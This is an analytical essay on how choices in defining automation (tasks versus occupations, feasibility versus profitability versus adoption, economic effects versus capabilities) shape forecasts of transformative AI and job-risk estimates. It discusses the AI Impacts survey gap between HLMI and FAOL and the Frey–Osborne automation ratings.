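# How definitions of automation shape forecasts of transformative AI

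## Tasks, jobs and the choices inside a definition of automation

Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, usually by taking over much of the work that people now do. Economists and AI researchers forecast when it will arrive and how it will affect growth, wages and jobs. Their forecasts differ widely, partly because they disagree about AI and the economy and partly because they mean different things by automation. AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition of "powerful AI" can easily double or triple the median forecast.

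A timeline forecast gives the probability that something will have happened by each of several dates. In 2021, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His median was therefore 2060, the date by which he thought it as likely as not to have arrived. This is a weaker claim than predicting that it will arrive in 2060, because he left roughly a one-in-three chance that it would come after 2100 or not at all. A forecast that gives some probability to "never" has no average date, which is a good reason to quote medians. The median also depends on how the event is defined. Karnofsky meant AI that could essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which might arrive well before AI that can also do jobs such as cutting hair.

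Cotra's remark is partly arithmetic. If AI that can do all of an office job unsupervised arrives three years after AI that can do most of it, someone who expects the easier milestone in two years expects the harder one in five, a wait two and a half times as long. For someone who expects the easier one in forty years, the same three years add less than 8 percent to the wait, which is negligible given the general uncertainty. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, addresses this by giving about a 6 percent chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 and spelling out what the term means, so the 6 percent doesn't apply to looser definitions.

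Median forecasts can also change when the question stays the same. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft, the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal followed one question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when a general AI system will outperform most people on a broad set of cognitive and physical tasks. The median answer was 2062 in 2020 and 2032 by late 2024. That thirty-year shift mostly reflects changed beliefs about AI. They also cited a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that powerful AI might come as soon as 2026, and noted that his slightly different definition could explain some of the gap between his date and the Metaculus median.

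### Work as a set of tasks

Most economic work on automation starts from tasks. A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, that somebody can assign to a person or a machine. An occupation is a job title covering a set of tasks that one worker does. In a review of attempts to predict automation, the research group Epoch AI explains that it makes sense to start with tasks because technology has dramatically changed what secretaries and software engineers do all day without fully automating either occupation.

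In Joseph Zeira's 1998 growth model, firms can make each of many intermediate goods by hand or with machinery, and they buy the machinery once wages are high enough to make it the cheaper method. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided tasks into routine ones, which follow explicit rules, and non-routine ones, such as problem-solving and complex communication. In their model computers replaced people in routine tasks and complemented them in non-routine ones, and its predictions matched the evidence on labor demand. AI has since made the division less clear, because many non-routine tasks have become easier for machines.

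In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's version of the task-based model, production requires a range of tasks, and each task goes to labor or capital, whichever does it more cheaply. Automation moves a task from labor to capital. Machines can also improve at tasks they already do, and new tasks for people can appear.

A task can move from workers to machines because machines get cheaper or because workers get more expensive. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue that if machines that do all work can be built, however expensively, rising wages will eventually make them profitable, even if the machines never improve. By this reasoning, the delay between when such machines become possible and when they become profitable could be very long but would be finite.

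### Five choices

Anyone who defines automation makes five choices, including people who never mention them.

One choice is the unit of analysis, which can be a task, an occupation or a whole sector. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers whether machines could fully take over each of 70 occupations, then extrapolated the answers to the rest. They estimated that about half of US employment was at high risk of automation. Melanie Arntz and colleagues reworked the analysis in 2016 using individual tasks, and the high-risk share fell to 9 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The two figures cover different countries, but Epoch AI found that task-level studies typically produce much lower estimates, since most jobs include something a machine can't yet do.

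Farming is highly mechanized task by task, but it is not automated at all if automation means that the whole sector could run without people. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that if nobody could do any farm work, output would drop by 100 percent, as it would have in the year 1000, because tractors and harvesters don't run farms by themselves. If people kept working but lost the machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent.

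Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also differ in which tasks they cover. Trammell and Korinek describe AGI as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Korinek's paper with Donghyun Suh, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), uses the term for AI that can perform all tasks humans can. Plumbing and nursing consist largely of tasks that only the second definition covers, so a forecaster who thinks robotics will lag should give the two definitions different dates.

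Definitions also differ in whether AI must be able to do the work, be profitable to use, or actually be in use at firms. Most of the prediction methods in Epoch AI's review rate what is technically possible and set aside costs, incentives, the reorganization of workflows and society's decisions about what to allow. There can be a large gap between what is technically possible and what firms actually use. OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark of realistic job tasks, with the help of hundreds of experts. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it while the economic effects of AI remained muted. This is partly because the benchmark doesn't fully reflect real work, so the result is weak evidence even about what AI could do.

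Some forecasters deliberately define their milestones by how AI is actually used. In January 2026, Cotra proposed in Planned Obsolescence a milestone she called a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that, together with their chips, power plants and robots, could keep copying themselves if every human died. AI that could run the power grid but had never been given the job would not qualify. She considers this an advantage because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations quickly once they can, so anyone who doubts that has a substantive disagreement with her about the future. She forecast that the milestone would more likely than not be reached within ten years.

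A definition of automation must also specify what role humans may still have. A machine may do a task alone, make the person doing it faster, or let someone with less skill do it. Epoch AI complains that much of the literature on measuring automation doesn't carefully separate these cases. People can still be useful even under "full automation". Cotra's definition for AI research, for instance, allows a company's progress to slow by up to 25 percent after it fires its entire technical staff, a threshold she calls arbitrary.

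The last choice is how good and how cheap the machine's work must be. "As well as a human" could mean as well as an average worker, a skilled one or the best in the field. If a definition requires only that a machine be able to do the task, at any price, then a machine that reviews a contract perfectly for $10,000 meets it, even though no law firm would pay that much.

### One office, several percentages

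A hypothetical insurance office shows how much the results of these choices can differ. It employs clerks and adjusters. Each claim requires ten six-minute tasks, or an hour of work. An hour of work costs the office $40, so each task costs $4.

| Task | Occupation | AI can do it | AI is cheaper | The office uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the claim | Clerk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check the policy | Clerk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
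| Request missing documents | Clerk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Draft the decision letter | Clerk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Staff the front desk | Clerk | No | No | No |
| Estimate repairs from photographs | Adjuster | Yes | No | No |
| Screen for fraud | Adjuster | Yes | No | No |
| Inspect damage on site | Adjuster | No | No | No |
| Interview witnesses at the scene | Adjuster | No | No | No |
| Check finished repairs on site | Adjuster | No | No | No |

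AI can do six of the ten tasks, so the office is 60 percent automated if we count every task AI could do. If we count only the tasks where AI is cheaper than people, the figure is 40 percent. AI costs $1 for each of those four tasks, but it would cost $6 each for estimating repairs and screening for fraud, because the specialist software is expensive and its mistakes cost money. The office so far uses AI for two tasks, so it is 20 percent automated if we count adoption. The share of occupations that AI could fully automate is 0 percent, because both occupations include tasks that only people can do.

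Readers can agree on every entry in the table and still arrive at different numbers. The numbers also change in response to different events. If pay rises to $70 an hour, or $7 a task, the two $6 tasks become worth automating, and the profit figure rises from 40 to 60 percent even though AI's abilities haven't changed. If only work at a screen counts, the four tasks that need a person on the premises drop out. AI can do all six remaining tasks, so the same office is 100 percent automated by the standard of what is possible.

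Lowering the bar for an occupation has a similar effect. AI can do four of a clerk's five tasks, so if 80 percent of a job's tasks is enough, half of the office's occupations count. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed a working definition of this type, AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. The office would fall short of it because only one of its two occupations counts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that the list of tasks changes over time, and that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks people did in 1800. The same problem arises in the office. If the clerks take on two new six-minute tasks, auditing the AI's entries and answering complaints about them, adoption falls from two tasks in ten to two in twelve, or 17 percent, even though machines still do the same work as before.

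The date by which half of the office's work is automated depends on the definition. If a task counts as automated once AI can do it, the office has already reached that point. If using AI must also be profitable, one more task has to become cheaper to do with AI. If the office must actually have adopted AI for the task, it will reach half in three years, assuming it adopts AI for one more task a year. If only fully automatable occupations count, the office reaches half when a machine can staff the front desk, because that is the last of the clerk's tasks to become automatable.

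### Effects and capabilities

The table describes automation by what machines can do and where people use them. Many definitions of transformative AI specify only the result. Karnofsky (2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) also uses the comparison with the industrial revolution, but describes a change of far greater speed and scope.

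According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, set the threshold for transformative AI at growth in total factor productivity (TFP) of at least 3 to 5 times the historical average. TFP is output per combined unit of labor and capital. The policy institute RAND describes it as the growth in output per hour that remains after subtracting the contributions of better-quality labor and more capital per worker. If TFP normally grows by 1 percent a year, it doubles in about 70 years. At three times that rate it doubles in about 23 years, and at five times in about 14.

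A much higher threshold, often called explosive growth, is annual growth in output of at least 30 percent, roughly ten times the average of the industrial age. An economy growing at 30 percent a year doubles in about 2.6 years. So even forecasters who all define transformative AI by its economic effect may be predicting the dates of very different events, ranging from a few decades of very good growth to growth without precedent in economic history.

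Defining AI this way is reasonable because governments care about its consequences, which could be enormous even if AI doesn't match people at everything. But a comment on Karnofsky's Cold Takes post raises cases that the definition handles poorly. The commenter notes that the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Software may therefore already count as having had an impact as profound as the industrial revolution's, depending on how much of the growth one credits to it. A strict growth threshold can also be too narrow, excluding AI that remakes society over 150 years while the economy grows by 1 percent a year. The second objection seems stronger because better accounting wouldn't remove it.

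AGI usually refers to a capability instead. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition settles three of the five choices. It covers physical as well as cognitive work, it depends on what the systems can do rather than whether anyone has adopted them, and it leaves people only a small role. It sets no cost limit, and "most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages.

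That looseness has made it hard to settle whether a model qualifies as AGI. When the commentator Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition, Cotra replied in Planned Obsolescence that it could not yet do some useful things that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said the model likely marked the onset of AGI. Journalists asked the company's president, Greg Brockman, whether this was a formal declaration. According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he answered that AGI no longer served as a contractual trigger, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which gives no way to check a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

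Both kinds of definition use the term "transformative AI". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines it by capability: unaided machines can perform every economically valuable task better than humans, and would fully automate human labor if put to use. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, who elsewhere use the TFP threshold, described transformative AI to contributors to a conference volume with Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a data center". In Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, the phrase means millions of AI systems that equal or surpass the best human thinkers at nearly every kind of cognitive work, each running 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Under the TFP definition, such a country would count as transformative only if it tripled TFP growth, and whether it would do so is a question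 for economics.

Defining transformative AI by productivity growth makes its forecast date depend on economic theory. Two forecasters could agree that by 2030 AI will do every cognitive task as well as skilled people. One expects firms to reorganize quickly and TFP growth to triple by 2035. The other expects the tripling in 2055 because she agrees with the economist Ben Jones, whose chapter in that volume argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit the speed of innovation even with unlimited AI intelligence. They would give the same year for AGI, in the cognitive sense, but their dates for transformative AI would be twenty years apart, although they agree about AI's capabilities. Measurement can add a further delay. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, a 2026 paper that surveys growth models, describes the "productivity J-curve", in which firms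 spend heavily on reorganization before any gains show up in the statistics.

Trammell and Korinek explicitly build the theory into their definition, which counts AI as transformative when it makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. With a fixed number of workers, extra machines add less and less to output if the elasticity is below one, because labor is the limit, but can keep output growing if it is above one. Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity between capital and labor today is no greater than one. If AI raised it far enough, they expect much faster growth under almost any standard assumptions, along with a steep fall in the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers.

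The same machines can meet their definition but not the TFP threshold. In their simplest case, robots substitute perfectly for workers and can build more robots. Output then grows exponentially even if the robots never get better, because the stock of robots keeps growing, and the labor share falls toward zero. Growth accounting attributes all of that growth to additional capital, so TFP doesn't rise. An economy that was doubling every few years with hardly any income going to wages would therefore not contain transformative AI by the 3-to-5-times test.

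## Automating every task and automating every occupation

In the insurance office, AI could do 60 percent of the tasks but neither of the occupations. If it could do all ten tasks, it could do both occupations. So the choice between counting tasks and counting occupations can matter a great deal before full automation, but it shouldn't affect the date at which machines can do everything. The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers for that date in both ways. In its latest published survey, those asked about tasks and those asked about occupations gave answers about seventy years apart.

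### Two questions and their answers

AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the last two rounds. For the 2023 round, the researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15 percent. To fit in more questions, they gave each person a random selection, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. One group of 1,714 people answered a question about tasks, and another of 774 answered one about occupations.

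The first group forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told them to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore aspects of tasks "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. It also asked them to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption.

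The second group estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would arrive. The survey defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, even if the machines haven't been built yet, as long as people could build them. The same instructions about jury members and feasibility applied.

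| Survey | 50 percent chance of HLMI | 50 percent chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The groups also disagreed about the near future. In 2023, the HLMI group gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027, while the FAOL group gave a 10 percent chance of FAOL by 2037. Those dates were 4 and 14 years after the survey. The dates for a 50 percent chance were 24 and 93 years after it, so the FAOL group's wait was between three and four times as long at both probabilities.

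These answers are now three years old, and in at least one field AI has moved much faster than the respondents expected. They thought AI would write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it produced publishable mathematical theorems or solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. AI had done both of the mathematical tasks by late 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it even more. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Its lead author, Katja Grace, wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", and she had not updated that statement by June 2026. The dates in the table, which come from surveys in 2023 and earlier,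 are therefore probably later than those the same researchers would give now. The gap between the columns has been more stable, appearing in all three rounds.

### Why FAOL should not come later

The two columns conflict if we accept a short argument:

1. An occupation is a complicated task, or else a set of tasks together with the task of coordinating them.
2. When HLMI arrives, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.
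3. So when HLMI arrives, machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and that is FAOL.
4. FAOL therefore can't come after HLMI, and anyone who gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047 should give FAOL at least 50 percent by 2047.
5. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held about the same beliefs, and the FAOL group's date should have been 2047 or earlier.

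If anything, FAOL should come first. A machine could be a better and cheaper truck driver overall while still being worse than people at tying down an oddly shaped load. It would then meet the standard for automating the occupation but not the standard for automating every task. FAOL's definition is also slightly more lenient, since it requires only that the machines could be built.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, because the groups are large and three surveys point the same way. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap, and that if the two terms refer to the same event, it would seem to be a framing effect, meaning that people answered differently because of how the question was asked. That wouldn't be very surprising, since only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.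 The rest may have been forming a view as they read.

### Testing the explanations

AI Impacts asked only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue undisrupted, so the FAOL group may have been allowing for wars or a general collapse, but this is a poor explanation for the whole gap. The HLMI group gave 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047, or about 30 percent by 2037 if interpolated linearly. The FAOL group gave 10 percent by 2037. If both groups had the same event in mind and differed only in this assumption, the FAOL group must have expected disruption to lower the chance of that event by 2037 from about 30 percent to 10 percent. They would have had to believe, without being prompted to consider disruption, that a breakdown of science within 14 years was more likely than not.

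A more promising idea is that people read FAOL as a question about adoption. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, and respondents may have estimated when that economy would arrive, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Some direct evidence for this comes from AI Impacts, which tests its questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they think the questions mean. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote in a January 2024 preprint of the article that, from their experience with this testing, it seemed possible that respondents took FAOL to require adoption. The journal version omits this remark.

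Misread instructions are unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap, though. Both definitions require machines to be cheaper than people, which removes the usual economic reason for delay. Respondents would have to expect law, habit and a preference for human service to keep people employed for two generations in jobs that machines could do better for less money. Some may believe that, but it is a strong view to attribute to the average of 774 people.

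The preprint also suggested that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The survey used "task" for both kinds of work, and its list of 39 milestones, which it asked about separately, includes folding laundry and installing the wiring in a house. But each respondent estimated dates for only four tasks from that list, and only about four of the 39 clearly need a body. If the tasks were assigned evenly at random, nearly two thirds of respondents would have seen no physical task, so the list can't have done much to correct the impression that "task" excludes physical work.

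The FAOL group gave a later date for machines being able to do the whole job of an AI researcher, their own profession, than the HLMI group gave for machines being able to do every task. AI research happens mostly at a computer, so slow progress in robotics can't explain that difference. It could still explain some of the further gap between automating AI researchers and automating every occupation.

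The order of the questions probably matters more. Before dating FAOL, respondents dated four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to think of an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and date that too. The date for "all occupations" depends on the slowest one, which respondents had just tried to identify. The HLMI question had no such step, so respondents may well have pictured typical tasks rather than the hardest ones when they read "every task". If so, the FAOL answers are more considered, and the widely quoted HLMI date of 2047 is earlier than respondents would have given after more thought.

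Searching for a last occupation may also have led respondents to neglect the instruction to ignore the advantages of being human. Those advantages are easy to set aside for jury duty, but a respondent trying to think of the last human job might choose priests or heads of government, and it is hard to say what remains of a priest's job without the parts for which being human helps. The search can't fully explain the inconsistency, though, because it came after the question about AI researchers, and the date given for them was already too late to be consistent with HLMI in 2047.

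The remaining ambiguity is in the word "task", which respondents may have taken to mean work that someone has already specified. Most of the 39 tasks on the survey's list are of this kind, including translating text and writing simple Python code from a specification. A job also contains responsibilities that nobody has written down. An AI researcher, for example, has to decide which problem is worth a year's work and notice when an experiment has failed in a way that no one anticipated. If respondents didn't count these responsibilities as tasks, the premise that occupations consist of tasks is false in their sense of the words, and they could consistently put FAOL later. They would be expressing a substantive belief that machines able to do any well-specified piece of work will arrive decades before machines able to do any job.

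This reading fits the answer about AI researchers better than the others do. It seems the most likely single explanation for the gap, with the search for the slowest occupation adding to it. But the evidence is thin, and people may find it harder to imagine automating their own work than anyone else's. According to AI Impacts, respondents also skipped the AI researcher question more often than any other, although 90 percent of those who saw it answered.

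### Years, probabilities and fitted curves

Some wording effects in the survey have nothing to do with definitions. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. It gave the other half dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked how likely the milestone was by then. Someone with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both questions. In 2023, forecasts from respondents asked for years reached a 50 percent chance of HLMI after 17 years, compared with 34 years for those asked for probabilities. The difference was also roughly twenty years in the earlier rounds.

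This can't have caused the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because AI Impacts used both formats in both groups. But changing the format doubled the expected wait without changing the event, which gives a sense of how much such dates can move for no good reason.

The 50 percent dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, averages the curves, and takes the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. That year falls within the period respondents were asked about for HLMI, but not for FAOL. Half of the FAOL group gave no probability for any date more than about fifty years away, so for them a date like 2116 comes from the shape of the curve. The curve also has to approach 100 percent eventually, so it can't represent the view that some occupations will never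 be automatable.

When a forecast curve is flat, a small difference in probability becomes a large difference in years. Between 10 and 50 percent, the HLMI curve rises by 40 points in 20 years, or 2 points a year. The FAOL curve takes 79 years to rise as much, or about half a point a year. If everyone became 5 percentage points more confident, the HLMI date would move by about two and a half years and the FAOL date by about ten. This helps explain why the FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier in 2023, while the HLMI date moved by 1 year and then 13. The questions were almost identical each time, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so their wording can't explain those shifts.

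Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 data and pooled the two groups into one forecast, with a median of 2073. He notes that fitting curves and aggregating them both require judgment calls. Pooling the groups is also a judgment call. It makes sense if both groups were answering the same question and the wording pushed one too early and the other too late, because their actual beliefs would then probably lie in between. But if the groups had different events in mind, the pooled median isn't a forecast of either event.

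### How later writers choose a number

A writer reporting when AI researchers expect machines to match people at everything can thus choose between 2047, 2073 and 2116. Most press coverage has used the earliest. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* takes its headline from the HLMI question, while the forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* relies on Adamczewski's pooled chart. Both report their numbers accurately, but they give readers very different ideas of what the field believes.

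There is a reasonable case for preferring HLMI, but it supports 2047 only as a date for tasks in the narrow sense, and in that sense HLMI might not imply FAOL. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had progressed toward human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far from the 93 from FAOL. The extrapolation covers one area at a time, though, so a respondent could expect every area to reach human level in 19 years without expecting machines to be able to run a hospital.

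The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, when estimating FAOL, in the same words it used for HLMI. Yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, states that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". That reading would remove most of the conflict between the two estimates, because a long delay between invention and use is at least consistent. Grace and her colleagues suspected some respondents of making the same mistake, and its appearance in the review is mild evidence that the phrase "full automation of labor" is easy to misread this way. The review also presents an unproven explanation of the answers as a fact about the question.

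The meaning of HLMI has also changed. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the term for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and participants in the group's previous forecasting exercise gave it a median date of 2030. Some of the 17-year difference between 2030 and 2047 must come from dropping physical work from the definition, and some from asking different people, so it is not all a change in opinion.

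Superforecasters also give later dates when a question mentions replacing labor. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave "advanced AI" a 50 percent chance of existing by 2060, but in a follow-up survey they gave AGI only a 13 percent chance by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or that has a comparably profound effect. These definitions differ more than those of HLMI and FAOL, so the answers may be consistent. A forecast of "advanced AI" is therefore weak evidence about the end of human work, even when it comes from the same group of people.

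Survey results can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, asked its panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed in line with a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent. The institute's report at first presented this as the probability of the scenario, which is a different quantity. If every panelist were certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid", the probability that most of the panel would choose it would be zero. After a critic pointed out the problem in November 2025, the institute restored the original wording, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

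The Forecasting Research Institute's newer definition of AGI, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers both tasks and occupations. AI has to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The experts' median forecast was 2050, assuming AI meets this definition before 2100. The definition explicitly excludes physical work and allows AI to fall short on a few tasks, whereas AI Impacts left its respondents to work out both points for themselves.

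### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The existing surveys can't settle the matter because everyone in the FAOL group saw the same combination: the word "occupation", the label, the example jobs and no clause about disruption. A new survey could vary these features separately. It would ask some respondents to date "every task" and others "every occupation". Within each group, it would also give each of five additions to a separately drawn random half of respondents: a request to first name the hardest example they could think of, the clause about disruption, the label "full automation of labor", a sentence stating that physical work counts, and a sentence stating that open-ended responsibilities count.

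Six such choices make 64 versions of the question. Each comparison would use all of the roughly 2,490 people who answered in 2023, with about 1,245 on either side, because the other variations would balance out. This holds even though each version would have only about 39 people.

The explanations predict different results. If people leave physical work out of "tasks", the sentence about physical work should make their dates for tasks later and barely change their dates for occupations. The sentence about open-ended responsibilities should have the same effect if the narrow reading is right. If looking for the hardest case is the cause, people who do it should give late dates even for tasks, and people who don't should give earlier dates for occupations. To test the adoption reading, the survey could ask another random half of respondents both when machines could do the work and when they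 will actually be doing it. People who had been mixing the two up could then give the later date separately, so their feasibility date should be earlier than the single date they would otherwise have given.

It would also help to ask the same people both questions, in random order, and let them revise their answers. Many would presumably notice that their dates conflicted. If they mostly moved their FAOL dates earlier, the original late dates were an artifact of the wording. If they mostly moved their HLMI dates later, the 2047 forecast was the artifact. Those who changed neither date could explain what they thought a job involved besides tasks.

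An easier test would use answers that AI Impacts has already collected. The FAOL group had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and where they wrote it down, their choices could show what they saw as the obstacle. Answers such as plumber and electrician would point to physical work, while executive and scientist would suggest open-ended responsibility. If many respondents named priests or politicians, that would mean they had not managed to ignore the advantages of being human.

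## Exposed, profitable and adopted tasks in job and productivity forecasts

Economists estimating how many jobs are at risk from automation had to choose between tasks and occupations, as AI Impacts' respondents did. Their best-known estimates for the United States are 47 percent and 9 percent of jobs, although both use the same set of expert judgments. More recent forecasts mostly concern productivity, and two that use the same formula differ by a factor of ten. The gap depends partly on whether a task counts once AI could help with it, once using AI would be profitable, or once firms use it.

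### Jobs at risk

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) started from O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills in each occupation. With AI researchers, they rated the 70 occupations they felt most confident about, giving each a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment with enough data could do all of its tasks, and a 0 if not.

Frey and Osborne used a statistical model to rate the remaining occupations. O*NET scores every occupation on nine characteristics that they associated with work that is hard for machines, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model learned how these scores related to the experts' labels, then estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. When they trained it on half of the labeled occupations, it reproduced the labels of the other half well. This shows that the experts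 judged consistently, though their judgments could still have been wrong.

The 47 percent is the share of US employment in occupations with an estimated probability of being automatable above 70 percent. That probability expresses confidence that machines could do the whole job, not the share of its tasks they could do. Frey and Osborne expected these occupations to become automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not predict that 47 percent of jobs would disappear, or estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public acceptance.

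Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. They took an international survey that asked individual workers about their tasks and assigned Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to the American respondents according to occupation. They then estimated how the probability varied with workers' tasks, education and other characteristics, and used the result to predict a probability for each worker's job. Only 9 percent of American workers had a predicted probability of 70 percent or higher. That equals their OECD-wide figure, so the drop from 47 percent does not come from comparing different countries.

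Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent chance of being automatable, but only 24 percent of these clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, rated at 92 percent, only 4 percent do. The argument that these jobs are therefore harder to automate assumes that such contact is a real obstacle to machines. Some of this contact may exist only because people do the work, since a company whose software keeps the accounts doesn't need meetings between bookkeepers.

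Part of the drop may also be a statistical effect. Suppose half of all jobs have a true score of 90 percent and half have a true score of 10 percent. If the survey answers capture only some of the difference, the model might predict 65 percent for the risky jobs and 35 percent for the safe ones. The average is still 50 percent, but the share of jobs above the 70 percent threshold falls from half to zero. Arntz and colleagues' predictions lie closer to the middle than Frey and Osborne's, which Arntz and colleagues attribute to variation in tasks within occupations. That is surely part of the explanation, but a high threshold exaggerates the narrowing, whatever its cause.

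Nedelkoska and Quintini, in *Automation, skills use and training*, repeated the exercise for the OECD with finer occupational categories and a closer match to the obstacles that Frey and Osborne's experts had identified. IZA World of Labor (2018) reports that they put 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries above the 70 percent threshold. Another 32 percent of jobs had a probability between 50 and 70 percent, and the OECD describes these as likely to change significantly. Together the two groups make up 46 percent of jobs. This is close to Frey and Osborne's 47 percent only by coincidence, because the 46 percent includes jobs with a probability as low as 50 percent. Journalists could present the study's results as alarming or reassuring, depending on which threshold they use.

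### How the ratings have fared

More than a decade after Frey and Osborne's forecast, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared its risk ratings with US employment between 2019 and 2024 for 70 occupations, about a tenth of the original list. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in occupations rated above 70 percent and by 6 percent in those rated between 30 and 70 percent. Both groups did worse than the low-risk occupations, so the ratings had some predictive value.

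Moderate-risk jobs did worst, but this probably means little. The averages appear to weight every occupation equally, regardless of how many people it employs. Employment of models grew by 131 percent, and without that one occupation the high-risk average would also be a fall of about 6 percent. The sample is also unusual, because it consists of occupations with especially high or low scores on a measure of how useful Microsoft's Copilot is for their work. Results for individual occupations varied widely. Employment of telemarketers, whom Frey and Osborne rated at 99 percent, fell by 51 percent, while employment of industrial truck and tractor operators, rated at 93 percent, rose by 28 percent.

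Employment is an indirect test of Frey and Osborne's forecast, which was about what machines could do. They seem to have been wrong about which work would become automatable first. They expected it to be transport, office and production work, and expected jobs requiring creativity or social intelligence to stay hard to automate for decades. They considered mathematicians fairly safe because the work requires original ideas, yet AI now solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years. Broady and colleagues observe that writing, programming and customer service, much of which looked safe in the original ratings, are now among the work that AI can help with most.

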